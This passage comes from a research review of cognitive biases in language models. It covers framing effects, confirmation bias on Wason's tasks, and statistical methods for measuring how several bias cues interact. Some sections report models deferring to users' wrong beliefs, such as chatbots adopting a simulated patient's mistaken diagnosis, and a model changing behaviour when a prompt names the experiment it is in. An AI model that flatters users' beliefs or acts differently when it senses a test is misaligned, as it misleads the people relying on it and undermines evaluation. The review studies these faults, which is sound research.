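They also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. Students who decided after opening no cards or one card chose the safe option in 69% of the gain scenarios and 49% of the loss scenarios, a gap of 19 points. There was no clear gap when students opened two or more cards before deciding, although the margins of error were wide.

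This is weak evidence about people and a poor basis for comparing them with models. All the students saw the outbreak and the reserve fund first, described as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, described as losses. The 19-point difference could therefore reflect the topic or the order as well as the wording. The students also chose how much to read, and they read less as the survey went on. They opened at most one card in 28% of the gain decisions and 54% of the loss decisions, so the groups may differ in tiredness or interest as well as in what they had read.

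### Models that reason before answering

Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answer directly. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared these "conversational" models with reasoning models (20 models in total) and with 360 people. They concluded that whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses had little effect on the reasoning models but a large effect on the conversational ones. People were closer to the reasoning models. In pairs of open models from the same family, training in mathematical reasoning seemed to account for much of the difference.

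But the experiment's two wordings described different outcomes. Each of its three basic choices had a version that put the word "lose" before the same amounts. One choice was between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500, and its loss version was between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. Somebody who wants the best average result should take the gamble in the first version, where it gains 4,000 on average, and the certain loss in the second, where the gamble loses 4,000 on average.

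The consistency score follows this logic, so a model scores higher if it switches. A cautious person who chose the certain amount both times would get the lowest possible score on this pair, even though those choices are coherent. Ge and colleagues have good evidence that reasoning models calculate average payoffs reliably for both gains and losses. Their experiment does not test whether the models would ignore a change in wording alone.

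Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that framing can still affect reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues found insensitive to framing, changed its advice in about a third of Zhang's comparisons, as did GPT-5, another reasoning model. Zhang's scenarios stated the chance of success but usually not what success would be worth, so a model could not calculate which choice was better. Reasoning may reduce framing effects mainly when such a calculation is possible.

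*The Long Road to the Same Answer* makes a more direct comparison by pairing reasoning models with versions from the same family that answered immediately. Across six biases, including framing, the reasoning version was no less biased in any of the four families. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the comparison used the same model with reasoning on and off. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias either, though the range of lengths was limited. Claude's reasoning averaged about 620 tokens (words or parts of words) at the highest setting, and GPT-5.1's was under 120 at every setting that allowed reasoning.

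In that experiment, framing moved answers by about a third of the scale, in the opposite direction to the human effect. This result rests on only five scenarios, and Malberg and colleagues found the human pattern with scenarios from the same collection. *The Long Road* cannot establish whether the newer models, the choice of scenarios or the repeated sampling explains the difference. The reversal may also explain why Knipper and colleagues found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than others, since they counted only human-like errors in their survey.

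### Recognising a famous experiment

The disease problem has appeared in so many textbooks and articles that models' training data probably includes it, along with the usual result. A model that answers it as people do may be reproducing published descriptions of how people answer.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, examined this possibility with gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model answered either the original problem or one with the same structure about an invented logistics failure. Half the prompts presented the problem as a routine task, and the other half named the kind of psychology experiment the model was taking part in. Bose compared how often the model chose the certain option under gain and loss wording.

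| Scenario | Framing gap, experiment not named | Framing gap, experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 2 points | 62 points |
| Invented problem | 2 points | 79 points |

Without the experiment's name, the disease problem produced almost no effect, so the model was not simply repeating a remembered result whenever the famous text appeared. Memory of the published figures also cannot explain why the effect was larger on the invented problem. Bose suggests that the model may have learned a general script for how people behave in framing experiments. Alternatively, the name may have changed the model's behaviour by signalling a test, or it may have acted as an instruction to show the effect. Giving the model the name of a different experiment would help to separate these explanations, but Bose has not yet tried this.

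Describing the model's character could reverse the effect. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as sceptical and independent-minded, the model chose the certain option less often with gain wording than with loss wording, by 32 points on the disease problem and 46 points on the invented one.

Naming an experiment does not affect every model. Bose also ran a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several other participants give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The model gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority when the experiment was not named, but did so 83% of the time when it was. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the experiment was named. The framing result comes from one model and one scenario of each kind, so it may not hold for other models or scenarios.

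The near-zero effect in the unnamed condition may hide a change in how strongly the model preferred the certain option, because it chose that option almost every time under both wordings. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found such a change in Jev 1.13, the newest model in these experiments. Jev is built for quick decisions and returns a choice with probabilities instead of written text. On the disease problem, it chose the certain option in every response under gain wording and in 97% under loss wording, so its choices alone would suggest that it was nearly immune to framing.

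Its probabilities moved much more. Loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points, from roughly 5% to 40%, which was usually not quite enough for the model to choose it. The shift matters if software acts on the probability. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a system that handles a customer's request automatically at 80% confidence and otherwise passes it to a person.

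When Imperatrice and colleagues edited the disease problem, the effect reversed, and loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by 11 points. The human-like shift therefore depended on the original wording, as we would expect if familiarity with that text played a part. But they tested only one edited scenario, so some other difference between the two texts could be responsible.

Results from the classic problem are therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle an unfamiliar decision. A large effect may depend on the famous scenario, and a small one may only mean that the model strongly prefers the certain option. The outbreak scenario also increased the effect in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment. Without it, the gaps for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o fell to between 0 and 3 points whenever the models could read cards. The models may have recognised the problem or responded to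 the statement that 400 people "will die", which was more explicit than the gain version. They could also have recognised the other three scenarios, which share the number 600 and the one-third split.

This objection applies less to Zhang's results. The scenarios do not offer a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble or reuse the numbers from the disease problem, and the main prompts never mention framing. The models still changed their advice in about a third of comparisons.

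## Do models favour what they, or their users, already believe?

Researchers use "confirmation bias" for two different faults in language models. In the first, a model forms its own guess and then looks mainly for evidence that fits it. Wason studied this in people, and it can happen without any cue in the prompt. In the second, a model goes along with an assumption that the user has put in the prompt. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) uses the term in the second sense, for a tendency to reinforce what a prompt presupposes even when the available information does not support it.

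A model could have one fault without the other. For example, it might test its own guesses carefully but still defer to users' beliefs.

### Guessing a rule about three numbers

A test of whether a model favours its own guess has to let the model choose its evidence. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of Wason's 2, 4, 6 task. The model sees three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule and guesses the rule. In each of 45 rounds, it then proposes three numbers of its own, learns whether they fit, and guesses the rule again. Nobody tells it whether its guessed rule is right.

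In one example, the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even, and the game starts with 12, −36, −36. The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets a yes both times, and repeats its guess after each. Both tests fit the guess as well as the hidden rule, so neither could show that the guess was wrong. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have shown this, because it breaks the guessed rule but still gets a yes. Testing 2, 4, 5 next would get a no, which points towards even numbers.

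Jhaveri and colleagues divided the number of tests that went against the model's current guess by the number that fitted it. In Wason's experiment, this ratio averaged 1.79 for the students whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for the others. For the language models it ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all of them mostly ran tests that fitted their guesses.

The researchers also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One was to pick a feature of the previous example and test numbers with the opposite feature. The other was to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that do not. The paper's total of eleven models includes three Qwen3 models counted twice, with reasoning on and off. The table shows the average share of hidden rules that the models found.

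| Models | Standard instructions | Test the opposite | Find two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an average rise from 42% to 56%, which matches the results for the six models with reasoning. Without reasoning, one instruction helped slightly and the other made results worse. GPT-4o found 11% of the rules under the standard instructions, all on its first guess, so its tests did not help it find any of them.

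Models that ran more tests against their own guesses generally found more rules, but this explains only part of their success. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised the share of rules it found from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of such tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. QwQ-32B found 9 points more rules when told to test the opposite, but its ratio hardly changed. Failure may also partly cause a low ratio, because a failed game continues to the last round and gives the model more time to repeat the same kind of test.

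The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models on 72,000 of the tests that each had proposed under the "opposite" instruction. Afterwards, the models found about as many rules without the instruction as they had with it. They also did better on a different puzzle, in which a player works out which objects switch on a machine, though untrained models told to test the opposite did better still.

Some of the benefit seemed to carry over to mathematics. Jhaveri and colleagues told the models when an answer was wrong and let them try again up to five times. The trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% of the problems from AIME 2025, an American school competition, while the untrained one solved 33%. On a harder set, the figures were 40% and 30%. Training improved the 32-billion-parameter model's scores by only 7 and 2 points, which could be chance. The scores include problems solved at the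 first attempt, so they do not isolate the ability to revise an answer. The task also only loosely resembles the number task, because a model that has just been told its answer is wrong does not need to look for evidence against it.

### Is it wrong to look for confirmation?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that some behaviour that researchers call biased is a reasonable response to the task. In one example, researchers trained GPT-3 to classify descriptions of drug pairs, 85% of which described no interaction. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and expected the model to spread its answers evenly over the five categories. But it favoured "no interaction", which they called availability bias. Thorstad replies that it was reasonable for the model to favour the most common category when it had no other information about the drugs.

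He makes a similar point about models that copied faulty lines of code from a prompt, a behaviour other researchers had called anchoring. The lines closely resembled a correct solution, and the models had learned from prompts whose writers seldom tried to mislead them. Relying on such material is an error only if the model gives it too much weight, and the experiment did not measure how much weight was appropriate.

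Thorstad's remaining case is the selection task, another of Wason's experiments. Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the rule is that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. The player chooses which cards to turn over to test the rule. Only a card with an ace and no two can break it, so the logical choice is the ace and the seven. Fewer than 10% of people choose that pair, and many choose the ace and the two, as if looking for examples that fit the rule. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, made the logical choice about half the time at best and often turned over the two.

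Thorstad defends this choice with a theory by the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, in which people try to learn whether aces and twos go together. Suppose that one card in ten has an ace and one in ten has a two. If the rule holds, every two has an ace behind it, but if the sides are unrelated, only one in ten twos does, so turning over the two is very informative. Turning over the seven reveals an ace one time in ten if the sides are unrelated and never if the rule holds, so the player usually learns little from it. On this theory, the ace and the two are the best cards to turn.

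This defence is good when the question is whether two things are linked, but weaker when it is whether anything breaks a strict rule. Recent models often answer the second kind of question correctly. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 160 card-selection problems. Half used arbitrary rules about letters and numbers, and half used norms such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". With no examples in the prompt, the four reasoning models chose exactly the right cards in 68% to 100% of the problems about norms and 40% to 70% of the arbitrary ones.

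Their mistakes looked more like matching bias, a tendency to choose the cards that the rule mentions, than confirmation bias. Abe and colleagues put "not" into some of the rules, which changes which cards would confirm them. In problems about norms, gpt-oss-20B turned over the card that made the second half of the rule true 45% to 60% of the time when that half was positive, but 5% to 10% of the time when it contained "not". A model with confirmation bias would have turned it over in both cases.

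Some of this fits Oaksford and Chater's theory. If few cards have a two, then most cards have "not a two", and finding another one provides little information about the rule. But the theory explains Gemma 3 4B's choices less convincingly. With arbitrary rules, this model chose the card named in the first half of the rule 88% of the time even when a "not" meant that the rule did not apply to that card, so it seems to have overlooked the "not".

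Thorstad does not discuss the number task, and his defence of the card choices does not transfer to it. The instructions tell the model that there is a fixed rule and ask it to find it, so they cannot be read as setting a different problem. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge another defence, made by the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha in 1987, that a test that fits the guess can still refute it if the hidden rule is narrower. Suppose the game starts with 97, 67, 37 and the model guesses that all the numbers must be positive, when the rule is that they must all be prime. If the model tests 8, 6, 4, which fits its guess, the answer is no, and this shows that the guess is wrong.

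Tests that fit the guess can even be the better choice. Suppose the guess and the hidden rule each fit 10% of all triples, and half of the triples that fit one also fit the other. A random triple that fits the guess has a 50% chance of exposing the error, while one that doesn't fit the guess has a chance of only 5/90, or about 6%, because it exposes the error only if it fits the hidden rule. But if the hidden rule covers everything the guess covers and more, a test that fits the guess can never expose the error. Wason's students faced this problem when they guessed that the numbers rise by two, because any such numbers also fit the hidden rule that they be in increasing order.

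The hidden rules in the experiment ranged from "all cube numbers", which very few triples satisfy, to "at least one odd number", which seven in eight satisfy. Confirming tests were therefore a sensible way to begin some of the games, and the ratio alone does not show that a model reasoned badly. Continuing to run them after a series of yeses is harder to justify, because each yes makes it less likely that the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. The models with reasoning also found more rules in the same games when they tested opposites, so they were capable of using a better strategy.

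Thorstad leaves confirmation bias and framing effects for future work and does not claim that every alleged bias can be explained away. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad accepted that framing effects in models were real and undesirable.

### Patients who have made up their minds

Confirming a user's belief is a more immediate problem when people ask chatbots about their health. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) turned 1,273 questions from the American medical licensing examination into conversations. GPT-4o mini played the patient and described the case to another model over three rounds. The other model then chose one of four answers.

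Each case had two versions. In one, the patient gave a full, neutral account. In the other, the patient believed a plausible but wrong answer from the start, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest, though the facts against it were still in the conversation. Zuo and colleagues ran every version three times, and accuracy varied by less than a point between runs.

| Model | Neutral patient | Patient with a wrong belief | Wrong belief, o1-mini decides |
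|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 65.8% |

The patient's belief lowered accuracy by 7 to 39 percentage points and influenced which wrong answers the models gave. If their errors had been spread evenly across the three wrong answers, a third would have matched the patient's belief. The actual share ranged from 47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which therefore gave the patient's answer in about 61% of all cases.

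Changing the instructions did not help much. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Warning them to look out for the patient's bias changed accuracy by anywhere from −2.5 to +7.8 points, and telling them to separate facts from opinions made four of the six models do worse. Reducing the randomness of word choice did not help either, and it lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by a further 13 points.

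The last column of the table shows a more effective remedy, in which the original model still talked to the patient but o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, read the conversation and made the diagnosis. Accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the models and fell by one point for GPT-4o. Zuo and colleagues conclude that systems should separate conversation from diagnosis, and say the gains recovered around 90% to 140% of the accuracy that most of the models had lost.

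Much of this gain came from using a better diagnostician, since handing the decision to o1-mini also raised accuracy with a neutral patient, by 3 to 17 points. The gap between neutral and biased conversations when o1-mini decided both is a fairer measure of resistance to the patient. That gap was still 5.5 to 14.8 points, and for GPT-4o it grew from 8.5 points to 12.4. When o1-mini talked to the patient itself, it lost only 2.1 points, so separating the conversation from the diagnosis seems to have made it more vulnerable. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the first model's replies reinforced the patient's story in the record that o1-mini read.

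All seven models date from 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulated patients were more insistent than most real ones. The size of these losses is therefore a poor guide to how large they would be with current chatbots and ordinary patients.

### A belief without a story

The patients stated a belief, repeated it and arranged the evidence around it. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested a belief with little else attached. They told six models "I personally believe that" something was true, then asked a yes-or-no question about it. The ten topics included abortion, the French Revolution and whether gravity makes objects fall. They also tested the opposite of each belief and asked questions in both directions, so a model that ignored the user's belief would agree with it half the time.

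The models agreed with the user 47% to 57% of the time. The shift towards the user's view was clearest in Qwen 2.5 72B, at 56.5%. Gemini 3 Pro looked neutral at 50.3%, but 7.6% of its replies gave no definite answer. Of those that did, 54% agreed with the user, close to the figure for GPT-5 Nano.

Asking for one-sided evidence had much more influence. When the user told the model to focus on reasons that supported or challenged the stated belief, the answers went in the requested direction 59% to 84% of the time. Such a request can reasonably change which reasons the model lists, but it should not change the model's answer to a factual question. On gravity, the answers followed the request 68% of the time, compared with 50% for an unaffected model.

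The weak effect of a bare belief is consistent with the results for patients. Adas and colleagues used newer models, and their factual questions were so easy that a user's opinion carried almost no information. In Zuo's experiment, the models were often unsure of the diagnosis and learned about the case only from the person who held the belief. Timing may matter too, since Huang and Zhang found much larger shifts on moral questions when the user objected to an answer the model had already given.

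### One cue under several names

Zuo and colleagues describe their result as a mixture of effects. The patient's diagnosis acts as an anchor, the selective emphasis is a kind of framing, and a tendency to agree with users may add to both. Their experiment cannot measure how much each contributed. Separating them would require one patient who names the diagnosis but describes the symptoms neutrally, and another who slants the description without naming a diagnosis.

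*Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses* (Ermakova, Firsov and Kamps, CHIIR 2026) reports controlled experiments in which open models from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Llama families reinforced the premises of users' questions, favoured items that came first or stood out, and changed their conclusions with positive or negative wording. The paper treats these as three related biases. They overlap here too, since a single question can trigger more than one. "Why is this medicine so dangerous?" assumes that the medicine is dangerous and also describes it negatively, so a tester could classify the resulting error as confirmation or framing bias.

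The labels for these biases were already inconsistent in the days of GPT-4. In *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts on Large Language Model Outputs*, Sun and Kok (2024) added misleading sentences to questions about whether statements about sport were plausible. They classed "I think the answer is (B)" as confirmation bias, and it lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 by 7.3 points and of GPT-4 by 0.7. They classed "I think the given statement is true!" as availability bias, although it is also a user's opinion. They gave the same label to a sentence saying that a recent news article supported the statement, which other researchers would call an authority cue.

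Inconsistent labels cause more trouble when a study combines biases. Suppose a prompt includes the opinions of the user and a professor, who both think the answer is B. The model might have moved just as far towards B if the user had given the same opinion twice, so a researcher who reports that confirmation and authority biases reinforce each other may only have measured the effect of repetition.

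## How is the joint effect of several biases measured?

To find out whether two cues reinforce each other, a tester has to measure the effect of each cue alone and of both together. The standard method is a crossed experiment, which tests every combination. With two cues, this takes four versions of the prompt: no cue, only the first, only the second, and both.

Suppose the cases are medical questions with known answers. One cue is that a specialist favours a certain wrong diagnosis, and the other is that the user believes it. The table gives invented error rates for the four versions, or cells. In each symbol, the first digit is 1 if the prompt mentions the specialist, and the second is 1 if it states the user's belief.

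| | User gives no opinion | User believes the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No specialist | p₀₀ = 5% | p₀₁ = 20% |
| Specialist favours the wrong diagnosis | p₁₀ = 15% | p₁₁ = 38% |

The specialist alone adds 10 percentage points to the error rate and the user's belief alone adds 15, but together they add 33. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

I = (p₁₁ − p₀₀) − [(p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (p₀₁ − p₀₀)] = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀.

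The result here is 8 points, because the specialist adds 18 points when the user agrees and 10 when the user is silent. The joint effect is super-additive if the result is positive and sub-additive if it is negative. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) use this formula for joint causes of disease in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses it for trials of two treatments.

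### What "stronger together" can mean

A claim that two biases are stronger together could mean that the joint error rate is above the baseline, above the rate for the stronger cue alone, or above the rate expected from adding the two effects. In the example, a joint rate of 18% would be above the 5% baseline but below the 20% that the user's belief produces alone, so adding the specialist would have made the model slightly more accurate. A joint rate of 25% would be higher than the rate for either cue alone, but lower than the 30% expected from adding the two effects. The combined effect would be super-additive only if the joint rate were above 30%.

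Some cases may go wrong only when both cues are present. VanderWeele and Knol test for such cases by checking whether p₁₁ is greater than p₁₀ + p₀₁. If every case that failed with both cues also failed with at least one of them alone, the joint rate could not exceed the sum of the two single rates. In the example, 38% is 3 points more than 35%, so at least 3% of cases went wrong only with both cues. If neither cue ever prevents an error, a positive I is enough to show that such cases exist. That assumption is risky with language models, since in the experiment by Mammen and colleagues, a first-year student's endorsement made DeepSeek-R1 less likely to choose an option.

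Epidemiologists need such tests because they cannot observe the same life with and without smoking. A language model can answer the same case under all four prompts, so a tester can count the cases that fail only when both cues are present. Some cases will fall into that group by chance, so the tester also has to repeat each prompt.

### Four predictions from the same rates

The figure of 30% assumes that effects add up in percentage points. Other assumptions are just as natural and lead to different predictions.

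One assumption is that the cues cause errors independently. Of every 100 answers, 95 are right at the baseline. The specialist alone makes 10 of those wrong, or 10.5%, and the user's belief alone makes 15 wrong, or 15.8%. With both cues present, an answer is right only if it was right at the baseline and neither cue makes it wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.895 × 0.842, or 71.6%. The predicted error rate is therefore 28.4%.

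Another assumption is that the effects add up in log-odds, which means that each bias multiplies the odds of an error by a fixed factor. An error rate of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The specialist alone raises these to 3 to 17 (an error rate of 15%), a factor of 3.35, and the user's belief alone raises them to 1 to 4 (20%), a factor of 4.75. Together they should raise the odds by a factor of 3.35 × 4.75, or 15.9, to 0.84 to 1, which is an error rate of 45.6%.

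The two effects could also combine by multiplying the error rate itself. The specialist triples the rate and the user's belief quadruples it, so together they would raise it from 5% to 60%.

| What combines if there is no interaction | Predicted error rate | An observed rate of 38% is |
|---|---|---|
| Independent causes of error | 28.4% | Higher than predicted |
| Percentage points add | 30% | Higher (super-additive) |
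| Log-odds add | 45.6% | Lower (sub-additive) |
| Error rates multiply | 60% | Lower than predicted |

The same result can therefore count as reinforcement or as its opposite. VanderWeele and Knol show this with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The joint risk was 3 percentage points higher than if the separate effects had added, but 22% lower than if the risks had multiplied. They also note that if both factors have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales. Reporting that two cues "interact" without naming the scale therefore adds little to reporting that both have an effect.

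The right scale depends on the question. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would prevent more cancers, and only a calculation in percentage points shows this. A hospital that wants to know how many extra wrong diagnoses a combination of cues will cause should also use percentage points. But percentage points are a poor guide to what happens inside the model. Suppose a model drafts an answer and then checks it. Without cues, 20% of drafts are wrong and the check misses a quarter of those, so 5% of final answers are wrong. If the specialist makes 60% of drafts wrong, the error rate is 15%. If the user's belief makes the check miss every wrong draft, it is 20%. With both cues, it is 60%, twice the additive prediction of 30%, although neither cue changes what the other does. VanderWeele and Knol make the same point with a disease that develops in two independent stages.

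*Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012) offers template tables for reporting results on both the additive and multiplicative scales. For a test of a language model, publishing all four error rates is most useful, because readers can then calculate the interaction on any scale.

### Why independent evidence adds in log-odds

Log-odds have a special role because they are the scale on which an ideal reasoner adds up evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an answer B after two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, are

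odds(B) × P(E₁ | B)/P(E₁ | not B) × P(E₂ | B)/P(E₂ | not B),

provided that the two pieces are independent once the true answer is fixed. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece shifts the log-odds by the same amount whether or not the other is present. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses this decomposition to describe how a language model responds to its prompt.

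In log-odds form, the earlier formula says that a source that is right with probability r, on a question with k options, should shift the log-odds of the option it supports by log(r/(1−r)) + log(k−1). *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) derives this as a special case of a more general rule. If two independent sources are each right 90% of the time and support the same one of four options, they should multiply its odds by 27 × 27, or 729.

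A model that followed this rule perfectly could look sub-additive or super-additive in percentage points, depending on its starting probability. If it first gave B a probability of 5%, one source would raise this to 59% and both would raise it to 97%, so the interaction would be −15 points. If it started at 0.1%, one source would raise the probability to 2.6% and both would raise it to 42%, so the interaction would be +37 points.

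The sources in a prompt are often not independent. If a user believes a diagnosis because a specialist suggested it, the model should not count the user's belief as further evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) explains that even separate observations from one source provide overlapping evidence if the source's reliability is uncertain. Suppose a source answers a yes-or-no question and is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or a guesser who is right half the time. One report should multiply the odds by 2.3. Two agreeing reports should multiply them by 4.1, rather than the 5.4 expected if the reports were independent, because both might come from the guesser. A model that responds correctly can therefore show a sub-additive effect in log-odds.

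A model can give each cue the wrong weight and still add the weights correctly, so an additive result does not show that it reasons well. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) measured how far hints shifted the log-odds of an answer in a Qwen and a Gemma model when the prompt stated the source's accuracy. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but it increased the shift by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models also moved towards the hint when the prompt described the source as no better than chance.

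Models also differ in how much weight they give to evidence in general. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), sixteen pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis raised the odds of the true answer by a factor of about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 2.7 for Qwen3 with reasoning off. A tester should therefore predict the joint effect of several cues on a model from that model's responses to each cue alone.

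The Bayesian benchmark for a pure change of wording is a shift of about zero, so the ideal joint effect of an expert's opinion and a change of framing is the effect of the opinion alone.

### Interactions that another scale removes

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes the general problem using memory experiments. In its example, people forget more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. The memory itself does not necessarily fade faster in that condition, because researchers observe only the share of correct answers, which may have a nonlinear relationship to the quality of the memory. Of the four possible relationships Loftus drew, two preserved the difference in the rate of forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

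The same can happen with a language model that always gives its most probable answer. Suppose its log-odds for a wrong answer are −3 with no cue and each cue adds exactly 2. With one cue the log-odds are −1, so the model still answers correctly, but with both cues they are +1 and it gives the wrong answer. The table shows the interaction on three scales.

| Measure of the wrong answer | No cue | Either cue alone | Both cues | Interaction |
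|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Probability | 5% | 27% | 73% | +24 points |
| Answer given | Never | Never | Always | +100 points |

A study that recorded only the model's answers could find that two cues are harmless separately but seriously harmful together. This would be a danger to anyone relying on those answers, but it would not show that one cue strengthens the model's response to the other.

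Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the results in the same order. Loftus showed that this is true when the results cross over, meaning that a cue has one effect on its own and the opposite effect when combined with another cue, because such a change of scale cannot turn a rise into a fall. The joint rate of 18% in the earlier example is such a case, since the specialist raises errors from 5% to 15% when the user is silent but lowers them from 20% to 18% when the user agrees.

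If each cue has at least three strengths, a crossed experiment can reveal other interactions that no rescaling will remove. Suppose two cues can each be weak, medium or strong, and every cue raises the error rate. Suppose also that a strong first cue with a medium second cue produces more errors than medium with strong, and that medium with weak produces more than weak with medium. If the effects add on some scale, we can add these two comparisons and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, which implies that strong with weak produces more errors than weak with strong. If it does not, no rescaling of the error rate can make the effects additive.

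Researchers using standard statistical software may not notice that they have chosen a scale. They often analyse right and wrong answers with logistic regression, which gives a coefficient for the interaction in log-odds. *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (Ai and Norton, 2003) warns that this coefficient is not the size of the interaction in probability and can even have the opposite sign. In the medical example, the coefficient would be −0.31, while the interaction in percentage points is +8. A coefficient of zero would mean a joint error rate of 45.6%, nearly 16 points above the additive prediction.

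A simpler distortion arises because error rates cannot exceed 100%. If one cue raises the error rate from 5% to 60% and another raises it from 5% to 70%, the additive prediction is 125%. Even if both cues together made every answer wrong, the interaction would be −25 percentage points. The "verified source" note in Kumar and Chopra's experiment overturned up to 88% of a model's correct answers, which would leave little room for a second cue to increase the error rate.

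In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested instructions about output format, persona and urgency, separately and in combination. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 59.8% of the programming problems without these instructions, and each kind raised its score by 20 to 30 percentage points. Adding the three gains would put the score between 120% and 150%, which is impossible, so the researchers left this model out of their analysis of interactions. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, but they become unreliable near 0% and 100%, where one or two answers can change them greatly.

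Averaging over easy and hard cases can also create an apparent interaction. Suppose each of two cues multiplies the odds of an error by 9 in every case, so the cues do not interact in log-odds. Half the cases are hard, and their error rate rises from 50% with no cue to 90% with one and 98.8% with both. The other half are easy, and their error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.9% to 7.5%. The average rates are 25%, 45% and 53%. A tester who calculated log-odds from these averages would predict 67% with both cues and wrongly conclude that the combination was sub-additive. The tester can avoid this by calculating the log-odds for each case before averaging, using the model's stated probabilities or many repeated answers.

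### How many cases are needed

The interaction depends on four error rates, and each of them is uncertain. If every cell contains n different cases, its standard error is

√{[p₀₀(1−p₀₀) + p₁₀(1−p₁₀) + p₀₁(1−p₀₁) + p₁₁(1−p₁₁)]/n}.

For the rates in the medical example, the sum in square brackets is 0.571. With 500 cases per cell, the standard error is 3.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point interaction runs from about 1 to 15 points. With 100 cases per cell, the standard error is 7.6 points and the interval runs from −7 to 23, so the result would be compatible with strong reinforcement or with none. A study would need about 700 cases per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size.

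With 500 cases per cell, the interaction in log-odds is −0.31 with a standard error of 0.28, so it could easily be zero. Having the same 80% chance of detecting it would take more than 3,000 cases per cell. The tester could therefore report a super-additive effect in percentage points with some confidence, but could not say whether the effect was sub-additive in log-odds.

A main effect is easier to detect than an interaction. The specialist adds 10 points when the user is silent and 18 when the user agrees, so the main effect is the average, 14 points. With 500 cases per cell, its standard error is 1.7 points, half that of the interaction, because averaging the two differences cancels some of their random error and subtracting one from the other does not.

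Interactions are also usually smaller than main effects, which makes them harder to detect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) calculates that detecting an interaction as reliably as a main effect takes four times as much data if the two are the same size, and sixteen times as much if the interaction is half as large. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size, and the interaction estimates that reach statistical significance are on average more than three times too big. A small study that reports a large interaction has therefore probably overestimated it.

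These calculations assume that every answer comes from a different case, but testers often reuse cases. Asking the same 50 questions ten times each produces 500 answers, but a model that gets a question wrong once will tend to get it wrong again. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, those 500 answers contain about as much information as 91 independent ones. Paraphrases of one scenario raise the same problem. The analysis should treat all the answers to a scenario as a cluster, for example by averaging them before calculating the standard error.

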